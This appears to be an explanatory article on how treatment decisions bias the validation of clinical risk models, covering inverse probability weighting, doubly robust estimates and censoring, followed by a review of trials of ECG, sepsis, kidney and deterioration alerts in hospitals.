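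### Letting untreated patients stand in for treated ones

Suppose a hospital has 500 patients with severe disease and 500 with mild disease. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Without treatment, 40% of severe patients and 10% of mild patients die, and treatment halves both risks. A model gives every patient the correct untreated risk, so it predicts 250 deaths among the 1,000 patients, or 25%.

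| Disease | Treated patients | Deaths | Untreated patients | Deaths | Weight per untreated patient | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 85 | 500 | 80 | | 250 |

The records show 165 deaths, or 16.5%, so the model seems to overstate risk by half. The death rate among the 500 untreated patients is also low, at 16% (80 deaths), because four out of five of them have mild disease.

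Inverse probability weighting, which developers also use to build such models, corrects this mix. Severe patients have a 20% chance of going untreated, so each untreated one counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times, and the 100 untreated severe patients represent all 500. Mild patients have an 80% chance, so each untreated one counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times. The weighted total is 250 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 25%, which matches the model's prediction.

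Weighting untreated patients works only if the hospital records severity. Suppose doctors judge severity at the bedside and never write it down. The best possible model then gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 25%, which is still right on average. A researcher knows only that half the patients went untreated, so they count each untreated patient twice. This gives 160 deaths, or 16% again, so the model fails the test despite being correct.

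### Three assumptions

Let A be 1 if doctors treated a patient and 0 if they did not, and let Y be the recorded outcome. As before, Y0 is the outcome the patient would have without treatment. Let L be the recorded characteristics the researcher uses to calculate the weights.

- **Consistency:** if A = 0, then Y = Y0. An untreated patient's recorded outcome is the one that patient would have had under a policy of no treatment. Boyer and colleagues warn that this can fail in health records, where "treatment" may cover several different things. It also fails if treating one patient changes another's outcome, for example by taking up a nurse's time.
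- **No unmeasured confounding:** Y0 ⊥ A | L, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treated and the untreated would have had the same risk without treatment. Unrecorded severity breaks this assumption.
- **Positivity:** P(A = 0 | L = l) > 0 for every l that occurs among the patients. Every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. To score predictions of risk with treatment, every kind of patient also needs some chance of getting it.

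Take all patients with the same L. Under the first two assumptions, the share who both go untreated and die is P(A = 0 | L) × P(Y0 = 1 | L). Among the severe patients, this is 40 / 500 = 8%. Dividing by the chance of going untreated, 20%, gives their untreated risk of 40%. Positivity guarantees that the divisor is never zero. Averaging over all patients gives

P(Y0 = 1) = E[ 1(A = 0) × Y / P(A = 0 | L) ]

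where E is the average and 1(A = 0) is 1 for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones.

As in model development, L can include characteristics that the model doesn't use. Boyer and colleagues prove that the method can score any model fairly, including one whose developers ignored treatment or chose the wrong equation. The method's assumptions concern only the test data. Researchers can partly check positivity by looking for kinds of patient who are always treated, but they can't tell from the records whether a confounder is missing.

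### Weighted calibration, Brier score and AUC

The same weights can be used in the usual measures of accuracy. Let w be a patient's weight, which is 0 for treated patients, and let f be the predicted risk.

- Calibration compares the average prediction in a band of predicted risk with the weighted death rate in that band, Σ(w × Y) / Σw.
- The Brier score becomes Σ(w × (Y − f)²) / Σw.
- The AUC still averages the scores of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, but each pair counts w₁ × w₂ times. A pair of a severe patient who died and a mild patient who survived counts 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 times.

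In the example with recorded severity, the results are:

| Patients counted | Death rate | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as recorded | 16.5% | 0.64 | 0.145 |
| Untreated patients only | 16% | 0.68 | 0.120 |
| Untreated patients, weighted | 25% | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| Everyone, if nobody had been treated | 25% | 0.70 | 0.165 |

Ignoring treatment makes the AUC too low but the Brier score too good, so a researcher can't assume that the uncorrected figures are pessimistic.

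Dropping the treated patients can work well for checking calibration. The model's predictions for the 500 untreated patients also average 16%, so it appears perfectly calibrated. This works because the model uses severity, the only thing that influenced treatment. In simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, where the models also included everything that influenced treatment, dropping treated patients gave an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.01 and an AUC of 0.65. The true values were 1.00 and 0.67, and weighting gave 1.00 and 0.66. Weighting matters more when something outside the model influenced treatment. If the hospital records severity but the model predicts 25% for everyone, dropping treated patients makes the model look badly calibrated, whereas after weighting its average prediction matches the observed risk.

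### Guarding against a wrong set of weights

Real records contain dozens of characteristics, so a researcher has to estimate each patient's chance of going untreated with a second model, which may be wrong. The alternative is to model the outcome among untreated patients and apply that model to everyone. A doubly robust estimate combines the two. If m is the outcome model's risk for a patient, the estimate is the average over all patients of

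m + w × (Y − m)

If the outcome model wrongly gives everyone a 16% risk, it predicts 160 deaths. Among the 100 untreated severe patients, it predicts 16 deaths but 40 occurred, so the correction is 24 × 5 = 120. Among the 400 untreated mild patients, it predicts 64 deaths but 40 occurred, so the correction is −24 × 1.25 = −30. The total is 160 + 120 − 30 = 250, which is correct. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the corrections are zero and the answer is again 250. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong. Unrecorded severity makes both wrong, so a doubly robust estimate doesn't help with hidden confounding.

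Boyer and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 people each, 55% of whom were treated. The model's true AUC in an untreated population was 0.784, but the uncorrected AUC was 0.742. Weighting with a badly specified treatment model gave 0.762, and the doubly robust estimate with the same weights gave 0.782. Even with a correct treatment model, the weighted AUC varied about 2.5 times as much between simulations as the uncorrected AUC.

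In another of their simulations, the uncorrected score ranked two models in the wrong order. The uncorrected average squared error was 2.9 for an ordinary regression and 5.5 for a regression designed to predict untreated outcomes. The true errors without treatment were 3.6 and 1.0, and weighting recovered both.

One study compared two models of cardiovascular risk without statins, using 4,149 participants in an American study of heart disease, 288 of whom had a heart attack, stroke or coronary death. The first model ignored statins started during follow-up and the second accounted for them. The first had a slightly better uncorrected Brier score (0.069 against 0.072), but the second scored better on all three corrected versions.

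| Method | AUC, model ignoring statins | AUC, model accounting for statins |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Outcome model | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Weighting | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Doubly robust | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The paper's text describes the corrected AUCs as lower than the uncorrected ones, but its table shows them higher. The three corrected methods should agree if their helper models are right. Boyer and colleagues take the gaps between them as a sign that at least one helper model is wrong. The ranking of the two models therefore seems more reliable than any single AUC.

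### A test against experts' later decisions

When the true untreated outcomes are unknown, other evidence can help show whether the corrected score is closer to the truth. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) looked for such evidence outside medicine in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, using more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The treatment was an investigation of the family, and the outcome was another call about the same child within six months.

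When the researchers scored an ordinary model and a model of risk without investigation against recorded outcomes, the ordinary model looked better. The two tied on the calls that nobody had investigated. Under a doubly robust score, the model of risk without investigation did better on both discrimination and calibration.

Coston and colleagues then checked the models against social workers' later decisions, assuming that social workers judge risk competently. Children placed outside the home should have had the highest predicted risks, and children whose calls were not investigated the lowest. Only the model of risk without investigation showed this pattern. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, this model would have identified 73% of the children later placed outside the home, and the ordinary model a little over half. Its AUC for predicting placement was 0.62,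 while the ordinary model's was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. These results are useful support for the model of risk without investigation, although placement is a decision by social workers and not a direct measure of harm.

Treatment can also distort comparisons between groups. Black families were more likely to be investigated, which lowered their recorded risk. The better model therefore looked poorly calibrated by race on recorded outcomes but well calibrated on the doubly robust score. A hospital that treats one group more often than another could similarly misjudge a model's bias if it audits the model using recorded outcomes.

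### Treatment that starts during follow-up

Many patients are untreated when the model makes its prediction and start treatment months later. Keogh and Van Geloven handle this in two steps:

1. They stop counting a patient's follow-up on the day the patient departs from the stated treatment, which statisticians call censoring. To score predictions of risk without treatment, they censor patients when treatment starts. To score predictions of risk with treatment from day one, they drop everyone who doesn't start then and censor those who later stop.
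2. They weight the patients who remain by the inverse of their chance of having remained so far. This chance depends on how each patient's condition has changed. If a patient had a 10% chance of starting treatment in the first year and a 20% chance in the second, the chance of still being untreated is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the weight is 1 / 0.72, or about 1.39.

The researcher then calculates the measures as before, with weights that change over time. The weights must come from the validation data, because doctors may treat patients differently there than in the development data.

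Keogh and Van Geloven tested this in 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 patients each, about 53% of whom started treatment at some point. They compared it with the simpler approach of keeping only patients who never started treatment, which leaves too many early deaths in the data.

| Never-treated risk | True value | Never-treated patients only | Censoring and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio, good model | 1.002 | 1.145 | 1.002 |
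| Observed-to-expected ratio, model that overstates risk | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.857 |
| AUC, both models | 0.571 | 0.629 | 0.572 |

The simpler approach made the good model look as if it understated risk and almost hid the bad model's error.

Some simulations also deliberately broke the assumptions. When the treatment effect was stronger, weights that ignored the confounder put the observed-to-expected ratio 0.15 too low. Weights that used only the confounder's starting value put it 0.11 too low, so a single baseline measurement removed little of the error. The simpler approach was still worse, at 0.23 too high.

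Keogh and Van Geloven's model for the liver waiting list had an AUC of 0.781 for three-year risk without a transplant and 0.552 for risk with one. The observed-to-expected ratios were 0.983 and 1.060. The predictions are therefore much more informative about which patients will do badly without a transplant than about which will do badly after one. These figures may overstate the models' performance, because Keogh and Van Geloven split the data by record rather than by patient, so the same person could appear in both the development and validation data. They also used similar weights to build and test the models, so a confounder missing from both steps could make a wrong model appear accurate.

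Routine data often lack information the method needs, such as the dates when patients started and stopped treatment. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of cardiovascular studies, found that researchers often reported treatment in too little detail to judge its effect on their results.

### Where weighting breaks down

Positivity can fail in practice even when no kind of patient is certain to be treated. In the first example, the 500 untreated patients provide about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (Σw)² / Σw². If doctors instead treated 99% of severe patients, only five severe patients would be untreated, each with a weight of 100, and the 405 untreated patients overall would provide about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. The estimated risk for the whole hospital would be 15% if one of those five died, 25% if two died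 and 35% if three died.

A threshold policy leaves few high-risk patients untreated by design. Pajouheshnia and colleagues simulated doctors who treated 95% of patients with a risk above 18%. The model's true AUC was 0.67, but weighting gave an average estimate of 0.57, which was worse than ignoring treatment (0.59). The weighted estimates also varied widely across simulated datasets.

This limits what a hospital can learn after switching on a successful alert. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. If they override some alerts, the weights can be calculated, but the reasons for the overrides are probably unmeasured confounders. Withdrawal of life support is an extreme case, because few comparable patients remain on support to show what would have happened. The method is better suited to records from before the model went live, or to a holdout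 set.

Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases that were almost certain to get the treatment, because nobody needs a prediction to decide them. This is sensible if such patients will continue to be treated, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants a model to find out which of them could go without treatment.

Hidden confounding can make the weighted result worse than no correction. When Pajouheshnia and colleagues added a strong unrecorded predictor that also influenced treatment, weighting gave an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.38 and ignoring treatment gave 0.76, when the true value was 1.00. Doctors had treated the patients with high values of the hidden predictor, so the untreated patients weighted to represent them were much healthier. In Keogh and Van Geloven's simulations, by contrast, weighting usually came closer to the truth than the simpler approach, even when assumptions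 were broken. The size of the error depends on the strength of the missing confounder, which researchers can't observe.

### Four million records and a circular check

Sperrin and colleagues (2026) predict the risk of a patient, Jane, with and without statins and blood pressure drugs. Their paper shows how hard it is to score untreated risk even with good data. They ask separately whether the treatment effects built into such a model are correct and whether its predicted risks are accurate if those effects are correct.

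Their main validation addresses only the second question. For patients whose treatment differed from the one in the prediction, they calculated when the event would have happened, using the same treatment effects they had built into the model. Suppose 12% of people on a drug have a heart attack, and the researchers assume the drug cuts risk by a quarter. They calculate an untreated risk of 16%, and a model that makes the same assumption will tend to agree. If the drug really cuts risk by a tenth, the untreated risk is 13.3%, but the model still passes the check.

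Sperrin and colleagues tried assuming larger and smaller treatment effects when constructing the outcomes. Calibration hardly changed across all patients and changed slightly among those already on treatment. This is weak reassurance, because most of the outcomes barely depended on the assumed effect. The median patient was in their mid-thirties, and only 6.6% of men and 8.0% of women were taking blood pressure drugs at the start.

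They also tried Keogh and Van Geloven's method, which doesn't assume the treatment effects in advance. The model then appeared miscalibrated in a consistent direction. But a few patients had extremely large weights, and the effective sample size was only a small fraction of the actual number of patients. When the researchers used the same assumptions to estimate the treatment effects, the estimates were in the wrong direction. They concluded that their data supported neither positivity nor the absence of unmeasured confounding. Some patients were already taking the drugs when the records began, so the reasons for prescribing them may have been missing.

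Sperrin and colleagues were right to distrust the weighted result, and other researchers could use the same test. If weighting can't reproduce a treatment effect that trials have already established, weighted results about a prediction model deserve little trust. Rejecting the weighted result still leaves the predicted benefit of treatment untested in these records. The good calibration shows only that the model predicts risk well for people who continue as they are.

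### Control arms, sensitivity analysis and differences in practice

The best outside check is a randomised trial of the treatment. Treatment is assigned at random, so the control arm needs no weights. In the first example, a trial that randomised all 1,000 patients would have about 250 severe and 250 mild patients in its control arm. Of these, 125 would die, giving a risk of 25% whether or not anyone recorded severity. In simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, when treatment was random, dropping the treated patients gave the correct AUC and observed-to-expected ratio, though with less precision. Researchers can use the treatment arm in the same way to test the predicted risk with treatment.

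A trial that admitted only mild cases might show a 10% untreated risk but would provide no data on severe cases. Control patients may also start the treatment later, and the researcher then has to return to censoring and weighting. *The development and validation of prognostic models for overall survival* raises only one concern about using trial data, that some patients had received better care than the usual standard. A trial may also be too small, since observing 100 deaths takes about 400 control patients at a 25% risk but 2,000 at a 5% risk.

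A trial can also test the weights. If weighting gives an untreated risk of 16% for hospital patients who would have qualified for the trial, but the risk in the control arm is 25%, a confounder is probably missing. Agreement is weaker evidence that none is missing because, for example, errors in opposite directions for different patients could cancel out in the average. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) explains that such comparisons give only a lower limit on hidden confounding, the smallest amount that could explain the data.

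Without a trial, researchers can test how much hidden confounding would change the conclusion. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) replaces the assumption of no unmeasured confounding with a limit on a ratio, which here compares the untreated risk of treated patients with that of untreated patients who have the same recorded characteristics. In the example without recorded severity, the untreated patients have a 16% risk. If the ratio is between 1/1.5 and 1.5, the treated patients' untreated risk is between 10.7% and 24%, so the risk for the whole hospital is between 13.3% and 20%. The model's prediction of 25% would then be too high. If the ratio is between 1/2.5 and 2.5, the hospital's range is 11.2% to 28%, and the model may be right. The true ratio in this example is 34% / 16%, or about 2.1. The analysis can't reveal that figure, but doctors can be asked whether the patients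 they treated were about twice as likely to die without treatment as those they left untreated.

*Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026) describes a Bayesian version, in which the researcher assigns probabilities to different strengths of hidden confounding and gets a range of results that reflects this uncertainty. A hidden factor causes a problem only if it is linked to both treatment and outcome, so a researcher who is sure that either link is absent can ignore it.

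Comparing hospitals that treat different shares of similar patients is another way to check untreated risk, even if nobody recorded severity. If a second hospital has the same mix of patients but treats only 10% of the severe ones and none of the mild ones, 24% of its patients would die, close to the untreated risk of 25%. A straight line through the two hospitals' results (16.5% deaths with half the patients treated, 24% with a twentieth treated) reaches 24.8% at no treatment. The same comparison works between doctors in one hospital if a rota decides which doctor each patient sees. But a hospital that rarely gives one treatment may also differ in its other care or in the patients it attracts. If its nursing is also worse, the extra deaths will look like untreated risk, and a model that overstates that risk will seem correct.

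## What have trials and staged roll-outs of risk alerts found?

Scoring a model against untreated risk requires assumptions that hospital records can rarely confirm. Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by comparing patients whose doctors had an alert with similar patients whose doctors didn't, but few have done so. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care, covers 11 studies. Eight reported only a model's accuracy. The other three measured patient outcomes, and one of those was a randomised trial.

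### Two large trials in which fewer patients died

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a model can use it to estimate how likely a patient is to die soon. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial of such a model with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. Physicians in the alert group received the model's report and a warning message about each high-risk patient. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99. This interval includes reductions in the death rate from 30% to almost none.

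Most of the benefit was among patients whose ECGs the model rated high risk (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.90). Physicians got warnings only about these patients, which supports the idea that the warnings caused the benefit. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care. The reported reduction in deaths from heart problems is harder to believe. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart problems, against 2.4% of the control group. The hazard ratio of 0.07 has an interval of 0.01 to 0.56, so the true effect could be far smaller. The researchers could not fully explain how the alerts prevented deaths, and a physician cannot tell what to treat from a high risk of death alone.

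The CONCERN system calculates a warning score from patterns in nurses' records. Its published protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, explains that nurses who are worried about a patient watch that patient more closely, which changes the pattern of what they record. According to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, the trial randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the score, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death per 250 admissions.

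A 42% relative reduction in deaths is very large for a score in the records. The precision of that estimate depends on how much death rates vary between units for other reasons. If the two groups were equal in size, there were about 165 deaths in the intervention group and 285 in the control group. The units had about 810 admissions each. If 0.1% of the variation in deaths lies between units, the usual correction for randomising units rather than patients multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1.8, and the confidence interval for the absolute reduction is 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. If the share is 1%, the multiplier is 9 and the interval just includes zero. The trial's own analysis found the reduction significant, but the units included both intensive care and ordinary wards, so their death rates probably did vary a good deal.

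CONCERN also complicates Kamran and colleagues' criticism that the first Epic sepsis model drew its accuracy from what clinicians already suspected. CONCERN uses nurses' suspicions by design, and it would probably lose most of its accuracy if researchers counted only scores from before any nurse became worried. But a nurse's worry may not have reached the doctor who can order treatment, and a score that passes it on can help even if it contains nothing the nurse didn't know.

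### Sepsis trials and the speed of care

The randomised sepsis trials have mostly measured how quickly patients get antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes two of them. A cluster trial in a Thai hospital compared 256 sepsis patients whose doctors had a machine-learning alert with 318 whose doctors did not. The model had an AUC of 0.93, well above those of the standard bedside scores. With the alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

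The other trial randomised emergency patients at a single centre, of whom 598 had sepsis. The alert put a warning flag in the patient's record and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 was 24.1 with the alert and 22.5 without it. These patients had more to gain, because without the alert they waited over three times as long for antibiotics as the Thai patients. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the flag, but their effects can't be separated because the trial tested them together.

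*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the two trials and estimated that alerts cut the time to antibiotics by 11%, with an interval from a 49% reduction to a 56% increase. The interval is wide partly because there are only two trials and waiting times vary greatly.

### What the pooled trials can rule out

Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients outside intensive care for deterioration. They separated rule-based alerts, alerts from a fitted prediction model, and continuous monitoring by sensors. Their main analyses compared each type with standard care, using six trials for each outcome. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than under standard care.

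| System | Deaths, odds ratio (95% interval) | Urgent transfers to intensive care, odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Prediction model | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

If 5% of patients die under standard care, the interval for deaths with prediction models runs from 3.1% to 10.8%, so these trials can't exclude a large benefit or a large harm. Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in every comparison as very low.

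The pooled mortality analysis includes neither of the two large trials that found fewer deaths, so its result doesn't contradict them. The ECG trial can't have been included, because it had more patients than the 13,716 observations in the analysis. Yin and colleagues analysed CONCERN separately because its units included intensive care.

Of the nine trials that met the strictest criteria, Yin and colleagues judged only one to have a low risk of bias. In the CoMET trial, only some beds had a display of predicted risk. Clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into those beds, and the researchers stopped following patients in their original group after the move. If a patient left a bed without a display and then died, the death would not be counted in the standard-care group, so a useful display could look harmful.

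Rule-based scores have been studied for longer. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 review, found 20 studies of whether patients do better when hospitals use NEWS, a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. One was a Belgian cluster trial with 69,656 patients, in which nurses were given the score along with four hours of training and a set way to report concerns. Yin and colleagues pooled three trials of broad programmes of this kind and found that the odds ratio for cardiac arrest or resuscitation was 0.94 (interval 0.77 to 1.14). This estimate is much more precise than theirs for deaths and makes a large effect unlikely.

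### Right about the patient, with little to do next

A kidney trial shows most clearly that an alert can be correct and still not help. F. Perry Wilson and colleagues at Yale (2021) randomised 6,030 patients in six hospitals to care with or without a pop-up saying that the patient had acute kidney injury. The pop-up detected existing injury rather than predicting it. It used the standard definition, a rise in blood creatinine, so it was almost guaranteed to be correct. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others (relative risk 1.02, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

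In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of those in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the rest. This difference is too large to dismiss, though it may be due to chance because it comes from one subgroup of a trial with no overall effect. Acute kidney injury has no specific drug treatment, so the doctors who saw the pop-up had to decide for themselves what to change, and some may have changed the wrong things.

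Christopher Manz and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania (2020) tied their predictions to one action, talking with patients about their goals for care. Their model predicted which cancer patients were likely to die within six months, and had an AUC of 0.89 in an earlier silent test. In a stepped-wedge trial with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients, the clinicians received weekly lists of their high-risk patients, comparisons with their colleagues and text reminders to have these conversations with the listed patients. The share of visits with such a conversation rose from 1.3% to 4.6% overall, and from 3.6% to 15.2% among high-risk patients.

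In a longer follow-up, 7.5% of the patients who died had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, down from 10.4% before, but the researchers found no clear change in hospice enrolment or in intensive care near the end of life. The trial compared a package of predictions and reminders with usual care, so we can't tell how much the predictions contributed. Reminders alone might also have led clinicians to start more conversations.

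### Comparing live alerts with silent ones

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, introduced a deterioration alert in stages at 19 hospitals in northern California. The alert's model had an AUC of 0.82 in development. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts and phoned the hospital's rapid response nurse, who is trained in critical care and comes to ordinary wards. That nurse assessed the patient and worked with the doctor on a plan. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) compared 15,487 hospital stays in which patients reached the alert threshold after the system went live with 28,462 in which patients reached it but nobody saw an alert. Mortality within 30 days was 15.8% with the system and 20.4% without it. After adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

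Choosing comparison patients by their silent scores makes this design much better than a before-and-after comparison of all patients. The roll-out was staged, as in a stepped-wedge trial, but managers set the order instead of randomizing it. The adjustment also covers only differences that the hospitals recorded.

Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a smaller study with the same kind of comparison, covering 2,740 patients on four wards in New York. Staff on some wards received alerts about deteriorating patients, while on the others the software created alerts but didn't send them. Patients whose alerts reached staff were 43% more likely to have their care escalated, and fewer of them died. With only four wards and no randomisation, one unusually good ward could produce a difference like that.

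Researchers at Stanford evaluated an alert by comparing patients just above and below its threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Their hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that Epic's records software calculates separately from its sepsis model. A score of 65 or more prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to discuss the case together. Patients who score 64 and 66 are nearly alike, but only those who score 66 trigger the alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert. Unlike weighting, this method works with a strict threshold because it doesn't need untreated patients at every level of risk.

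*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) reports that patients at the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to have their care escalated, with an interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. Escalation here means a rapid response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. According to The Hospitalist, the study included 9,938 patients, but only those near the threshold inform the main estimate, so the design can't show what the alert did for patients far from it, such as those who scored 80. Escalations could also fall without patients getting any better if a nurse and a doctor who have just discussed a patient feel less need to call the rapid response team.

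The benefit at Mount Sinai came with more escalation, whereas the benefit at Stanford was a reduction in escalation. Yin and colleagues similarly advise caution in interpreting transfers to intensive care, because a transfer can mean that the patient got worse or that staff responded properly.

### The 18% fall in deaths in New Jersey

In July 2026 Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of the same Epic index at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, reports that a score above 60 sent a message directly to the rapid response team's phones. The software blocked repeat alerts for patients already receiving intensive or comfort care, and for those who had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

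RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system went live. The widely repeated figure of 18% is the reduction in the odds of dying in hospital after adjustment for patients' risk, and it applies only to patients in the highest-risk category. The equivalent reduction in risk is smaller. Starting from 23.1%, 18% lower odds means a risk of about 19.8%, a reduction of 3.3 percentage points, or 14%. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so differences between the patients account for part of the raw change.

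The study compared patients before and after the roll-out. The health system tested the alert at its main academic hospital and then introduced it quickly at the other ten, so the hospitals that did not yet have the alert could serve as controls only briefly.

The mix of patients in the high-risk group may also have changed. The score depends partly on vital signs and nursing assessments, and the programme trained staff to look for deterioration. If nurses began to measure patients more often, more patients with a brief abnormal reading would cross the threshold. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients (23.1%) died before the roll-out. If the group then gained 331 patients with a 5% risk of death and the alert saved nobody, there would be about 248 deaths among 1,331 patients, or 18.6%. Risk adjustment should remove some of this effect, but only as far as it captures how ill the extra patients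 were. Counts of in-hospital deaths also leave out patients who go to a hospice to die, and a visit from a critical care team can lead to that decision.

Rapid response calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, and transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. The increase in calls is the best evidence that the alert changed care, but it also affects any later test of the model. The Hospitalist describes the index as predicting a combined outcome of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. An alert that calls the team therefore makes its own prediction come true. Some of the 122 additional stays with a call per 1,000 high-risk stays would count as correct predictions only because of the alert, so the index could look more accurate than before in a test on the combined outcome. The treatment paradox would distort a test on deaths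 alone.

RWJBarnabas Health attributes the benefit to the combination of staff training, greater awareness, on-screen alerts and automatic calls. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm". That is plausible, and Kaiser Permanente had a similar result with trained staff who also had a duty to respond. But the study can't show whether training and extra calls would have worked as well with a simpler score.

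### Who answered the sepsis alert

The best-known evidence for a sepsis alert comes from a study of TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. The study examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert had identified before they received antibiotics. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not.

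All of these patients triggered an alert, so the comparison is between prompt and slow responses. Clinicians may respond faster to cases that are easier to recognise. Suppose 500 patients have an obvious infection and a 10% risk of death, and 500 have vague symptoms and an 18% risk. Suppose also that clinicians respond promptly to 400 of the obvious cases and 200 of the vague ones, and that a prompt response makes no difference to survival.

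| Response | Obvious cases | Vague cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within three hours | 400 | 200 | 40 + 36 = 76 | 12.7% |
| Later or never | 100 | 300 | 10 + 54 = 64 | 16.0% |

The difference is again 3.3 points, although neither the alert nor the prompt response saved anyone. Adjustment removes such a gap only if the records capture what made a case obvious. Clinicians may instead respond fastest to the sickest patients, in which case the true benefit would be larger than the measured difference. Even if prompt treatment did save lives, some of these patients would have received it without an alert.

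The COMPOSER alert warned emergency nurses about possible sepsis. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that after its introduction, the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose by 5 points. This was a before-and-after study, so time trends could have contributed to these changes. An alert can also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. If 110 of 1,000 sepsis patients die and the alert adds 209 mild cases who all survive, the death rate falls from 11% to 9.1% with no lives saved. Counting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency department would avoid this problem, but the effect would be much harder to detect among so many patients without sepsis.

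ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* describes a similar result in England. Patients flagged by an alert were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour, and deaths in hospital fell by a relative 14%. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but patients would also have received them faster if a sepsis campaign had prompted staff to treat everyone sooner.

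### Did the more accurate models help more?

Four of the systems allow a rough comparison of accuracy before use with results in use.

| Alert | Accuracy beforehand | What followed an alert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai sepsis alert | AUC 0.93 | Doctors saw a warning | Antibiotics within an hour for 8 more patients in 100 |
| Cancer mortality lists | AUC 0.89 | Weekly lists and text reminders | Conversations at 4.6% of visits, up from 1.3% |
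| Kaiser Permanente deterioration alert | AUC 0.82 | A remote nurse phoned a rapid response nurse | 16% lower risk of death |
| Yale kidney alert | Applied the diagnostic definition | Doctors saw a pop-up | No benefit, and more deaths in two hospitals |

Ranking the alerts by accuracy nearly reverses their ranking by survival benefit. That proves little, because an AUC for sepsis and an AUC for deterioration measure different tasks, the designs differ in strength, and measuring deaths was not an aim of two of the studies. But nothing in these results suggests that a hospital could have picked the most useful alert from its AUC. Yin and colleagues note that an accurate alert can fail because it arrives after staff have recognised the problem, nobody is responsible for acting on it, or clinicians do not trust it.

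Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of each step. Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients, 230 of whom would die. Staff have already recognised the danger in 60% of those 230, which leaves 92. They act on half of the alerts for these 92 in time, and earlier treatment prevents a quarter of the deaths among the patients they act on. The alert then saves about 12 lives, or 5% of the 230, which is the lowest intervention rate that Vaid and colleagues simulated. A model that found 10% more of the patients who would die would save about one more life. If staff acted on 90% of the alerts instead of half, the original model would save about nine more.

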